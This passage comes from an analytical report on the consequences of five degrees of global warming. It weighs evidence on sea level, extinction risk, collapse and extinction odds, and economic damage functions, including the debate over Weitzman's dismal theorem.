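| 2100 | 0.6–1.0 metres (likely range) | approaching 2 metres (low confidence) |
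| 2300 | 1.7–6.8 metres (low confidence) | up to about 16 metres (low confidence) |
| After 2,000 years at five degrees | 19–22 metres (low confidence) | no separate estimate |

The higher figures for sea level rise depend mainly on the Antarctic ice sheet. One proposed process is the collapse of ice cliffs. Floating ice shelves hold back much of the ice on land. If they break up, they may expose cliffs too tall to support their own weight, and each collapse could expose another tall cliff behind it. Researchers have seen too little of this to know how fast it would happen.

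The sea would rise by an average of about one metre a century over 2,000 years. Around 900 million people live on coastal land less than ten metres above the sea, and at that rate most of their land would be under water within about a thousand years unless they defended it. People could move in that time, though at great cost. Low-lying coasts would face worse storm floods much sooner, because each storm would start from a higher sea level.

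### How many species would be at risk

The IPCC's 2022 report on impacts gives a median estimate that 9% of land species would face a very high risk of extinction at 1.5 degrees of warming, and 15% at five degrees. The lowest estimate is about 3% at every temperature, while the highest rises from 14% at 1.5 degrees to 48% at five. The range is wide largely because studies make different assumptions about whether species can move to cooler places and how much habitat they can lose.

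The biologist Mark Urban reviewed 485 studies in 2024 and found a steeper rise, with about 15% of species at risk of extinction at 4.3 degrees and 30% at 5.4. Near five degrees, his estimate and the IPCC's median differ by a factor of about two. Both are estimates of species at risk, not of species that would disappear by 2100, since a species at high risk may survive for decades or recover with help.

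Each of the five great mass extinctions in the fossil record killed roughly three-quarters of species. The IPCC's highest estimate for five degrees is lower, although farming, hunting and pollution would add to the losses. Tropical coral reefs would fare much worse than average, since the IPCC expects more than 99% of them to disappear at two degrees.

### The Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum

About 56 million years ago, during the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, a huge release of carbon warmed the world by five or six degrees. This is the best natural test of what such warming does to living things. The warming took somewhere between 3,000 and 20,000 years, and the heat lasted for well over 100,000 years.

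The worst losses were on the deep-sea floor, where 30% to 50% of species of benthic foraminifera (single-celled organisms with shells) died out. Coral reefs shrank. On land there was no mass extinction. Many plants and animals spread towards the poles, and some mammals, including the earliest horses, became smaller. Early primates and the first relatives of today's deer and cattle spread across the northern continents.

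The survival of land animals is good evidence that five degrees of warming does not by itself make the planet uninhabitable. It is much weaker evidence that today's species would cope, because the warming then was far slower, about 0.017 degrees per decade at the fastest plausible pace, compared with 0.27 now. Animals could also move without cities, roads and farms in their way. The event provides no evidence about harvests because there was no farming at the time.

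The comparison can also make the future look worse than it is likely to be. The world was already about ten degrees warmer than in 1850 to 1900 when the episode began, so it became far hotter than a five-degree world would be. The carbon release was also several times larger than the emissions in the High scenario up to 2100. The loss of deep-sea species may have depended on the ocean already being warm and short of oxygen.

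### The IPCC's reasons for concern

Since 2001 the IPCC has summarised the dangers of warming under five headings, which it calls reasons for concern:

- threats to unique systems such as coral reefs and Arctic communities
- extreme weather
- harm that falls unevenly on particular groups
- total worldwide damage, measured in money, lives or species
- large and abrupt changes, such as the breakup of an ice sheet

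For each one, experts judge the temperatures at which the risk becomes moderate, high and very high. In its 2022 report, the IPCC defines high risk as severe and widespread harm, and very high risk as severe and widespread harm that is also irreversible or persistent and that people have little ability to adapt to.

In the 2022 report, all five reasons for concern reach very high risk somewhere between 1.2 and 4.5 degrees of warming. Only two did in the 2014 report. Jehn and colleagues cite research showing that, for all five, the risk at a given temperature has generally risen with each assessment. The IPCC used the same basic method in 2014 and 2022, so the latest increase is unlikely to come from a change of method. New evidence, including damage already seen at about one degree, probably explains much of it.

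The repeated increases in the risk ratings suggest that earlier assessments were too cautious, as Brysse and colleagues argued. A forecaster could reasonably expect the next assessment to raise the ratings again, but they are expert judgments and may also reflect growing public concern. They also assume little or no adaptation, so they are a poor guide to how much harm people would suffer. The scale has no level above "very high", so it cannot distinguish damage that societies could absorb from damage that would make them collapse.

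## Whether such warming could end civilisation or humanity

A claim that warming could end civilisation needs evidence beyond the IPCC's risk ratings. The best-known academic case is *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022). Luke Kemp studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, and his ten co-authors include several of the scientists behind the "Hothouse Earth" paper. *Climate Endgame* argues that there are ample reasons to suspect climate change could cause a global catastrophe and that scientists have barely studied how, but it does not claim that collapse is likely.

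Their definitions differ from the ones forecasters often use. They define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of humanity, with severe disruption to systems such as food supply, within "years or decades", and they call a loss of 10% "decimation". They also count three degrees of warming by 2100 as extreme, although that is close to the central estimate for the Medium scenario. On the estimates given earlier, three degrees is about thirty times as likely as five.

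### The argument of *Climate Endgame*

Kemp and colleagues give four reasons for concern, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Climate change contributed to the fall of many societies and to all five great mass extinctions. The link with mass extinctions is weak evidence about people, because the world warmed by five or six degrees 56 million years ago without a mass extinction on land. According to *Climate change and longtermism* (Halstead, 2022), hot periods and fast warming have not been associated with ecological disaster at any time since the Cretaceous began, 145 million years ago. However, *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) cites a 2021 study that found a mass extinction likely at 5.2 degrees of warming. Even so, people could survive the loss of many species. *Climate change*, a profile by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that in models, losing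 every pollinator would cut farm output by only about 10%.

The evidence is strongest for direct harm from heat and failed harvests. Kemp and colleagues add a projection that by 2070 about two billion people will live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 degrees. Only 0.8% of the world's land is that hot now, mostly in the Sahara, and 30 million people live on that land. The projection assumes fast population growth and an older high emissions scenario, SSP3-7.0, which reaches 2.8 degrees of warming by about 2070. The Medium scenario would reach the same temperature shortly before 2100, so its lower emissions would delay the heat rather than prevent it.

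People living in such heat would not necessarily die from it, though, and there is little research on how it would lead to deaths. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 9% discussed extreme outcomes or knock-on effects such as famine and war. In a 2023 chapter, Kemp concedes that the papers calling six degrees an "indisputable global catastrophe" never explain how the warming would lead to mass death.

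Knock-on effects are central to the argument. A cyclone might destroy a region's power lines just before a heatwave, or a food shortage might bring down a weak government whose neighbours then go to war. Kemp and colleagues compare this with the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, which spread from country to country. They also map where future extreme heat overlaps with today's unstable states, and mark the capitals of nuclear powers and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The map shows which places would be exposed, but not that heat would make a government fall or a laboratory leak. Some studies find that climate change worsens conflict where governments are weak or ethnic groups are already fighting. The claim that such crises could spread worldwide has not been established, but it is a reason for research.

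Finally, warming could leave humanity less able to recover from some other disaster, such as a nuclear war. Halstead, who is otherwise sceptical, accepts this. 80,000 Hours adds that rebuilding might be harder if people had already burned the fossil fuels, though it notes that this is not strictly an effect of climate change. Nobody knows how much warming itself would hinder recovery, but invented numbers can show how to include the effect in a forecast. Suppose a five-degree world has a 5% chance of global collapse from some other disaster, and the heat lowers the chance of recovery from 95% to 93%. Warming then adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of permanent collapse. If the chance of reaching five degrees is 1%, the overall contribution is 1 in 100,000.

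### What past collapses can show

According to Kemp's chapter, droughts or minor shifts in climate helped bring down dozens of states and empires, including the Bronze Age states of the eastern Mediterranean, the Assyrian and Khmer empires and the Western Roman Empire. Other causes also contributed in each case, and historians disagree about how much each one mattered.

Researchers need to count the societies that survived droughts, as well as those that collapsed, to judge how dangerous droughts are. Suppose a severe drought hit 100 ancient states, and 20 collapsed while 80 coped. A researcher who studied only the 20 would find a drought before every collapse and might conclude that droughts destroy states. Societies that adapted leave less dramatic evidence, and fewer people study them. In 2021 the historian Dagomar Degroot and colleagues criticised research on past climates for this bias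 towards collapse. The Dutch Republic, by contrast, grew rich in the seventeenth century during some of the coldest decades of the Little Ice Age.

The Maya city-state of Caracol allows a better comparison because it went through two similar droughts. It showed few signs of breakdown in one, but the other coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. Kemp thinks the main difference was that war and inequality had divided the city by the time of the crisis. Two droughts in one city are weak evidence, but they suggest that the state of a society matters at least as much as the size of the shock.

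Neglecting the societies that survived makes past climate changes look more dangerous than they were. But no farming society has lived through anything close to five degrees of global warming, so the past can also lead us to underestimate the danger. Modern societies can ship grain across oceans, which the Maya could not, though most Maya were farmers who could keep growing food after their rulers fell, and most people today could not feed themselves that way. Kemp and colleagues themselves advise care in drawing lessons from premodern cases. The historical evidence supports the claim that climate can help bring down a state, but it does not provide a probability that every state would collapse at once, and none of the past collapses came close to human extinction.

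### Whether research neglects catastrophe

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study collapse but denied that they neglect extremes. They counted how often the IPCC's two latest volumes on impacts mention each emissions scenario. About half of the mentions were of RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, which they consider implausible. They also objected that Kemp's group based its maps on SSP3-7.0, another scenario they consider implausible.

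Burgess and colleagues estimate that under SSP2-4.5, a scenario close to current policies, climate change would reduce world output in 2100 by roughly 2% to 15%. Even in the most pessimistic storyline, income per person would more than double in most countries. If a country's income per person doubles and climate change then reduces it by 15%, its people are still 70% richer than before.

Kemp's group answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. A scenario describes emissions, and a researcher who runs a crop model under SSP5-8.5 has not studied famine, war or the fall of governments. The group also said that relying on economic models with known flaws is poor risk management. This partly answers the growth argument. Gradual economic damage on this scale looks far too small to cause collapse by itself, but a model that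 leaves out war cannot show that war is unlikely.

The reply cited Jehn and colleagues' counts of temperature mentions in IPCC reports as a better measure. Three degrees or more made up just over 10% of those mentions. Kemp co-wrote those studies, and Pielke and Ritchie had published some of the scenario counts, so both sides relied partly on their own work.

The follow-up study by Jehn and colleagues counted about 11,000 mentions of warming levels in IPCC reports, and they checked a random 60 for each temperature. The first four assessments gave roughly equal coverage to warming above and below two degrees. The shift to lower temperatures began with the fifth assessment, in 2013 and 2014. The IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5 degrees explains little of the shift, because leaving it out only lowers the share of mentions of 1.5 degrees in the latest assessment from 49% to 45%.

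Their claim of neglect depends on comparing how often reports mention each temperature with how likely it is. The first study used Wagner and Weitzman's estimates for a greenhouse gas concentration of 700 parts per million, which give about a two-thirds chance of three degrees or more and a 10% chance of six or more. Those figures describe eventual warming and are out of date. The estimates given earlier for 2100 put the chance of three degrees or more at a little under 30% and of six or more below 0.1%. On that basis, the reports still mention three degrees and above only about a third as often as they should, but they do not mention six degrees too rarely. Probability is also an incomplete standard, because a temperature that would do far more harm deserves more study than its probability alone would justify.

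In an online exchange with Jehn and colleagues, Halstead objected that impact studies already focus on RCP8.5, and he posted IPCC charts on sea level, harvests, floods and species loss as evidence. One of the authors replied that he had not known this about impact studies, and that the rest of the reports probably obscured it. Another participant pointed out that the count of temperature mentions included chapters on how to meet the Paris targets, which naturally mention 1.5 and 2 degrees often. Halstead also wrote that the claim of severe neglect would have been true for warming above five degrees.

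Researchers therefore do study the physical effects of high warming a good deal, as Burgess and colleagues argue, but few studies follow those effects through to mass death or state failure, as Kemp's group argues. Neither count settles their dispute about collapse, because one covers emissions scenarios and the other covers temperatures.

Kemp and colleagues wanted the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change, which none of its fourteen special reports had covered. In a reply to another letter, they admitted that the panel is slow and that its consensus process tends to favour the least that everyone can agree on, but they thought that few other bodies had its credibility.

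### Arguments about alarm

Part of the dispute concerns the effects of talking about catastrophe. Burgess and colleagues note that fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy. They also cite a survey in which 45% of young people said that worry about climate change harmed their daily lives. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke adds that apocalyptic language is already common in speeches by the UN Secretary-General. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, support the research agenda but fear that it could make the problem look unsolvable. Kemp's group replied that models of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, had helped the movement for disarmament. These effects matter for how scientists present a risk, but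 a forecaster can set them aside, because how frightening a claim is does not determine whether it is true.

In *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist*, the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank, argues that most worst-case estimates have fallen to three degrees or less, and that campaigners responded by moving the threshold for catastrophe from five degrees to three. The first claim is wrong, since even the central estimate for the High scenario is above three degrees. Campaigners did make the change described in the second, but new evidence explains some of it. Joeri Rogelj told The New York Times (2026) that researchers are often finding the risks at lower levels of warming to be worse than they had thought. At three degrees, for example, flood damage could triple if nobody adapted. That supports more concern about serious harm at three degrees, but it is not evidence of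 mass death or collapse at that level.

The institute also points out that the death rate from extreme weather has fallen at least 25-fold while the world warmed by about 1.5 degrees. This is strong evidence that wealth, forecasts and shelters protect people from today's climate, but much weaker evidence that they would protect people from heat no city has yet experienced.

### The five-layer calculation

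In their reply to Burgess and colleagues, Kemp's group divided the risk of catastrophe into five layers: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome, the chance that all five avoid it is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

The 1% figures are assumed, and the calculation treats a failure in any one layer as enough to cause catastrophe. But very high emissions do no harm unless the climate responds and the impacts reach people. If catastrophe required failures in at least two of the five layers, the same figures would give a chance of about 0.1%. If it required failures in all five, the chance would be one in ten billion.

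Kemp's group adds that the layers are not independent. This is true, but the effect depends on which version of the calculation is right. When failures tend to come together, it becomes less likely that at least one layer fails and more likely that several do, which lowers the 5% and raises the 0.1%. The calculation is a useful reminder that moderate warming could still end badly in a fragile world, but it should not count as an estimate.

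### Published odds of extinction or permanent collapse

Few people have estimated the probability that climate change will end humanity. The philosopher Toby Ord did so in *The Precipice* (2020), and the other estimates in the table came later. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a collapse with no recovery.

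| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| Halstead | Extinction, direct effects | All time | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| Halstead | Existential catastrophe, indirect effects | Not stated | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | Extinction, direct effects | Not stated | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | Extinction, indirect effects | Not stated | About 1 in 10,000 |

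These sources are not fully independent. Halstead did his research for *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and has long worked with Ord. All of them belong to the effective altruism movement and draw on much of the same reading, so their agreement that the risk is low is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

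In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord explains that much of his estimate came from the chance that the climate is very sensitive. When he wrote the book, the IPCC's range left about a one in six chance of an equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) above 4.5 degrees. The IPCC has since narrowed the range, and emissions are heading for the lower half of the old scenarios, so he believes the risk has fallen, though he gives no new number.

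Ord's 1 in 1,000 can be roughly updated by supposing that it combined a 10% chance of extreme warming, in line with Wagner and Weitzman's estimate, with a 1% chance of existential catastrophe if that warming happened. Replacing the 10% with today's 1% chance of five degrees by 2100 gives 1 in 10,000. Keeping the old figure would mean believing either that five degrees has a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, or that most of the danger lies at lower temperatures. Ord did not calculate his figure this way, so the update shows only how a lower chance of extreme warming should affect the estimate.

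In his chapter, Kemp rejects Ord's number. He argues that nobody can measure a loss of "potential" without first agreeing on values, that Ord neglects indirect effects, and that even the best forecasters do poorly on questions more than a year ahead. He finds the writer Mark Lynas more convincing, who concludes in *Our Final Warning* (2020) that four degrees could threaten global collapse and that five or six could lead to extinction. But Kemp calls this an individual guess too, and his own answer is that nobody knows. The limits of long-range forecasting weaken an estimate of 1 in 10 as much as one of 1 in 10,000.

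More recent work has not improved on these figures. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reviews the likely causes one by one. He cites odds of 1 in 120,000 for a large asteroid strike this century and Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for an engineered pandemic, but gives none for climate change. He reports that Ord and MacAskill judge the direct risk from climate change very low, and that scholars still debate whether outcomes as severe as collapse or extinction are possible.

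### The direct route to extinction

Warming could kill everyone by itself only if it made all land too hot to live on or ended farming everywhere. The supply of fossil fuels limits how much warming people could cause. Halstead puts recoverable fossil fuels at one to three trillion tonnes of carbon, or roughly 3.7 to 11 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Burning all of it would most likely cause about seven degrees of warming, with a one in six chance of more than 9.5 degrees. A runaway greenhouse would need a carbon dioxide concentration of at least 3,000 parts per million, which that much fuel could not produce.

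80,000 Hours considers an even worse case, in which people burn all recoverable fossil fuel and the low clouds over the oceans then break up, taking warming to about 13 degrees. Outdoor work would be impossible for most of the year in the tropics and for about half the year in regions that are now temperate. Farming in India would probably fail. If all the polar ice eventually melted, the sea would rise by up to 80 metres and flood fifty major cities. One expert the charity consulted guessed that hundreds of millions of people would die. But much of the land would still be cool enough to live on and farm.

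The highest published estimate of deaths would not amount to extinction either. Richards and colleagues (2023) estimated that starvation would kill about six billion people by 2100 if warming reached 8 to 12 degrees or more. A commenter in the discussion *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming* objects that they assumed a fixed area of farmland, although people would plant crops in newly warm regions. Even without that correction, more than two billion people would be left.

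Kemp criticises Ord and MacAskill for replacing the question of whether humanity would survive with the easier question of whether some of the Earth would stay habitable or farmable. The criticism is fair for the overall risk, but the easier question is the right one for judging whether heat could directly cause extinction, because heat alone cannot kill everyone while large areas remain liveable.

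The very low estimates for this route are still too precise. 80,000 Hours argues that the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity already allows for unknown errors. A commenter on the profile replied that this allowance covers only climate sensitivity, not the effects of warming on people. A reader of the *Summary of John Halstead's book-length report* agreed that the risk is small but doubted that such reasoning could justify more than 99.9% confidence. If the whole argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and such a mistake would mean a 1 in 100 chance of extinction, that possibility alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, ten times the upper limit given by 80,000 Hours. A forecaster can reasonably put the direct risk below 1 in 10,000, but has little basis for choosing between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000.

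### The indirect route

Climate change could also contribute to extinction by making a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely. Most people who have studied the question think this is the larger risk. It is also harder to put an upper limit on, because physics does not constrain what governments might do.

Kemp's chapter gives an example set in 2075. Warming has reached four degrees, and a hurricane strikes New York. NATO responds by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which raises tensions that lead to nuclear war. The war stops the spraying, so the warming that the particles had masked returns within decades. Meanwhile, an altered smallpox virus has escaped from an evacuated laboratory. The few billion survivors cannot rebuild industry, partly because earlier generations used up the easily reached fossil fuels, and the last human dies in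 New Zealand.

The story requires about seven events: the warming, the spraying, the war, the end of the spraying, the virus, the failure to rebuild and the death of every last group of survivors. If the warming had a 1% chance and each later step a 30% chance given the ones before, the chance of all seven would be about 7 in a million. Hilton, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, makes the same point about such stories in general, though he accepts that there may be many of them. Adding up the chances of the stories people have thought of cannot give an upper limit on the total risk, because nobody knows how many they have missed.

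Halstead tried to estimate the indirect risk mainly through one path, in which warming damages farming, the damage leads to civil war, and the civil war draws in other countries. Researchers agree that climate has so far been a much weaker cause of civil war than poverty or weak government, but they disagree strongly about its future effect. They have studied its effect on wars between states much less, though a war between great powers would be the most dangerous kind. Halstead finds it hard to see how warming could drive a war between the United States and either Russia or China. He finds a warming-driven conflict between India and Pakistan, or India and China, more plausible, but thinks other causes matter much more. His best guess for the indirect risk is 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get an estimate above 1 in 1,000. He warns that almost no research exists on many of the quantities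 in his model.

80,000 Hours has also changed its estimate. *Climate change problem profile*, which discusses an earlier version of the organisation's page, quotes an indirect risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the later figure. Such a large change in one organisation's guess suggests that any single number is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

The indirect risk from warming is easy to count twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear war has a 10% chance this century without further warming and an 11% chance with it, and that such a war has a 1% chance of causing extinction. The extinction risk from nuclear war is then 0.11%, of which warming contributes 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. Someone who lists nuclear war at 0.11% and then adds climate change at 0.01% has counted warming's contribution twice. The mistake is hard to spot because forecasters who estimate the risk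 of nuclear war seldom state whether they have allowed for warming.

Dividing the blame among causes can also mislead. If a disaster needs both a drought and a reckless government, removing either one would prevent it. An expert on climate and an expert on politics could therefore each claim the whole risk, and their shares would add up to 200%. It is more useful to estimate how much the total risk would fall if the world warmed by two degrees instead of five. That is the part of the risk climate policy could remove, and estimating it doesn't require dividing the blame.

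Hilton puts the risk of extinction from nuclear war at 1 in 10,000 directly and 1 in 1,000 indirectly. For climate change to contribute 1 in 10,000 by making nuclear war more likely, it would have to account for about 9% of the combined risk. That is possible if warming badly damages relations between nuclear powers, but it is high for the modest warming that is most likely. Climate change would also add some risk through pandemics and other routes. A total of about 1 in 10,000 for extinction or permanent collapse caused by climate change this century is a reasonable guess, and anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 is defensible.

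### Mass death without extinction

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would be far more likely than extinction, but these authors have estimated its likelihood less carefully. 80,000 Hours says it has thought about it less. It guesses that even in the worst 1% of scenarios, early deaths from climate change are extremely unlikely to exceed a billion and would probably be spread over about a century. Even a billion deaths over that period would fall far short of a global catastrophe under the five-year definition.

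Warming could kill a tenth of humanity within five years only through a sudden shock, such as a war or harvest failures in several exporting countries followed by export bans. The world has had food price crises but no recent famine on that scale, and governments could feed people with grain now fed to livestock. Forecasters who think a shock that deadly is likely at five degrees have to explain why governments would not redirect the grain, while calling it nearly impossible requires assuming that governments would still be cooperating.

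## How much weight an unlikely disaster should get in a decision

If a forecaster puts the chance of five degrees of warming by 2100 at about 1%, a government still has to judge how much that outcome should count in its decisions. That depends on how large the harm would be and on how much worse people consider one huge loss than many small ones, neither of which changes the probability.

The table compares two hypothetical risks to the world's income. The last row assumes that each halving of income does twice as much harm as the one before it, which is one common way economists represent risk aversion.

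| | Moderate loss | Very large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 1% |
| Share of income lost | 4% | 80% |
| Average loss (chance × loss) | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Certain loss that would be equally bad | 2.0% | 3.8% |

Measured by average loss, the moderate risk is 2.5 times as important as the unlikely disaster. If large losses get extra weight, the disaster is nearly twice as important as the moderate risk. If the disaster cost 30% of income instead of 80%, it would matter much less than the moderate risk on either measure, so the comparison depends heavily on the estimate of harm.

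### What damage functions estimate

Economists usually estimate the harm with a damage function, a formula that turns a temperature into a percentage loss of world output. The best-known one belongs to DICE, a model of the economy and the climate that William Nordhaus began developing around 1990. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, give the formula for the 2023 version:

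Loss = 0.003467 × (degrees of warming)²

Three degrees of warming gives a loss of 3.1% (0.003467 × 3²), and five degrees gives 8.7% (0.003467 × 5²). Both losses are relative to output in the same year without warming.

Barrage and Nordhaus built the figure for three degrees by adding 1.6 percentage points from published studies, 1.0 from a study of tipping points, and 0.5 from their own judgment to cover everything else. They note that the published studies generally leave out extreme events, the loss of species and social unrest.

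Other estimates are much higher. Howard and Sterner (2026), in *Methodology Matters*, combined 105 estimates from 38 studies. Their formula gives nearly the same loss at three degrees as DICE when it excludes catastrophic effects and lasting damage to economic growth, and a loss about six times as large when it includes both. *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* uses damage functions built from models of physical impacts and estimates a loss of 10% to 12% at three degrees.

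Bilal and Känzig (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, reached the highest figures by measuring how world output changed after the whole planet was unusually warm or cool. Most earlier studies compared each country's output with its own temperature and found that a lasting degree of warming costs 1% to 3% of output. In Bilal and Känzig's data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, a global temperature shock scaled up to one degree lowered output per person by 14% after six years. They estimate that a permanent degree would cost more than 20%. Global temperature predicts droughts, storms and extreme heat better than local temperature does, and these extremes account for about half of their estimated effect.

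| Estimate | Loss at 3 degrees | Loss at 5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| DICE-2023 | 3% | 9% |
| Howard and Sterner, basic | 3% | 7% |
| Howard and Sterner, with catastrophic effects | 12% | 27% |
| Howard and Sterner, with catastrophic and growth effects | 18% | 37% |
| Bilal and Känzig | 53% | about 78% |

The figures for five degrees come from putting that temperature into the published formulas. The 78% is rougher than the others. In Bilal and Känzig's model the effect on productivity compounds, so doubling the further warming leaves about 47% of 47% of output, or 22%, which is a loss of 78%. Their own result for five degrees is a welfare loss of more than 50%, measured as lost consumption.

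Even a 78% loss would not necessarily make people poorer than they are now. If income per person would otherwise grow by 2% a year, people in 2100 would be about as rich as today. If it would grow by only 1%, they would have a little under half of today's income, a fall as deep as in the measurable version of collapse suggested earlier. On the DICE figures, output would not fall anywhere near that low.

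### How far to trust the estimates

The most prominent high estimate of climate damage in recent years did not hold up when other researchers checked it. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz and two colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a study in *Nature* that projected a 62% loss of world output by 2100. Critics found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan, and without that country the estimate fell to about a third of its size and matched earlier work (Retraction Watch, 2025). Another critic, Christof Schötz, argued that the study had understated its uncertainty and that its results were not statistically significant once this was corrected.

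*Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025 because the corrections were too large for an erratum. The authors agreed and, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), planned to submit a revised version. Their reanalysis lowers the projected loss of income by mid-century only from 19% to 17%, with a wider range, but Schötz thinks it still ignores many correlations between regional economies.

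A network of central banks and financial supervisors had just updated its climate scenarios using the retracted study, as the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* recounts. Howard and Sterner had also included it, and replacing it nearly halves the growth term in their formula, which lowers their highest figure for five degrees from 37% to about 33%. The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026), which Howard co-wrote, gives a central estimate of 7% at three degrees with the study left out. Removing it therefore doesn't bring the estimates down to the DICE level.

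In *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026) tested damage functions against actual economic growth between 2011 and 2019. They took International Monetary Fund growth forecasts, which leave out the effects of the weather, and adjusted them for the losses each function implied. The best functions reduced the forecast error by at most about 6%. The most severe ones implied that income per person should have shrunk in several countries where it did not. That is a reason to discount the most severe estimates, although they note that it does not necessarily invalidate projections for the distant future.

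Every damage estimate for five degrees is an extrapolation. The world has warmed by about 1.4 degrees, and the yearly swings that statistical studies rely on are mostly a few tenths of a degree. Bilal and Känzig acknowledge that they assume the same relationship holds for much larger changes. Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on their formula, which they fitted to estimates for one to four degrees. The choice of formula then matters more than the data, because we can't tell from damage at low temperatures which formula is right. If the loss is 3.12% at three degrees, the loss at five degrees would be 6.7% if losses grow with the 1.5th power of warming, 8.7% if they grow with the square, and 67% if they grow with the sixth power.

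Curtin and Burgess (2026) argue in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship* that historical data cannot reliably identify the effect of climate on whole economies, because the effect varies between places and changes as people get richer and adapt. They add that this does not mean carbon emissions are harmless. Their criticism applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. A forecaster could reasonably use an economic loss of 10% to 40% for five degrees of warming, though the true figure might lie outside that range.

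### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A 1% chance of five degrees of warming adds only 0.09% of output to the average loss using the DICE figure, and 0.37% using Howard and Sterner's highest figure. Martin Weitzman thought such calculations missed the real danger. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite, however unlikely the catastrophe is. He called this the "dismal theorem", and a simplified version has four steps.

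1. Suppose that future income depends on something that follows a bell curve, and that each standard deviation in the bad direction halves income. If scientists know the standard deviation, extremes quickly become negligible. Passing six standard deviations is about 290 times less likely than passing five.
2. Scientists do not know the standard deviation. They have to estimate it from limited evidence, so there is some chance that it is much larger than they think. Averaging over the possible values gives a fat tail, in which the probability of extremes falls slowly. With ten observations, the chance of passing five estimated standard deviations is about 1 in 3,700, instead of 1 in 3.5 million. Very far out, each further step is almost as likely as the last. Passing 101 is about 90% as likely as passing 100.
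3. People are averse to risk. If each halving of income hurts twice as much as the one before, the harm has no limit as income approaches zero.
4. Expected loss is probability times harm. Far out in the tail, each further halving is 0.9 times as likely as the last and hurts twice as much, so it adds 1.8 times as much expected loss. A sum whose terms keep growing has no finite total.

More evidence thins the tail but does not remove the problem. Even with a thousand observations, each further step far enough out is almost as likely as the last, and the sum still grows without limit. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to reduce the risk slightly. Weitzman wanted to show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can leave out the most important part of the problem, and he did not recommend such a sacrifice.

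### What the critics answered

Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem is correct but holds only under "limited conditions" on the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk.

One condition is that the tail is fat enough, meaning that the probability of larger losses falls slowly enough. If each halving of income hurts twice as much as the last, the expected harm stays finite as long as each further halving is less than half as likely as the one before. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing half of all income, and each further halving is a quarter as likely as the one before. If the first halving counts as 1 unit of harm, the contributions to expected harm are 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and so on, which add up to 0.02. If each further halving were exactly half as likely, every contribution would be 0.01 and the total would be infinite. There is no evidence on incomes that low that could show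 which pattern is right. Physical limits matter too, since the supply of fossil fuels makes warming of 20 or 30 degrees practically impossible.

The other condition is that harm has no upper limit. Nordhaus objected that a society that believed this would pay any amount to avoid even the tiniest chance of losing all its income, and no society behaves that way. People drive to work despite a small chance of dying on the way. If even extinction counts as a very large but finite loss, the expected loss is also finite.

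Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar argument in 2011 and added that a fat tail is not always worse than a thin one if harm has a limit. For example, if the worst possible harm is ten units, a thin-tailed risk with a 5% chance of three units has an expected harm of 0.15, while a fat-tailed risk with a 1% chance of three units and a 0.5% chance of ten has an expected harm of 0.08. Pindyck argued that the case for strict climate policy depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, whatever the shape of the tail.

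In the same symposium, Weitzman (2011) partly conceded the point, writing that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technical details of the theorem. The criticism rules out the infinite loss, but his warning about sensitivity still holds. For example, a fat tail might have a 1% chance of income halving, with each further halving 90% as likely as the last. If the calculation stops after ten halvings, the expected harm is about 4.5 times that of losing half of all income for certain. If it stops after twenty, the expected harm is about 1,600 times as large as that certain loss, so the analyst's choice of where to stop changes the answer by a factor of about 350.

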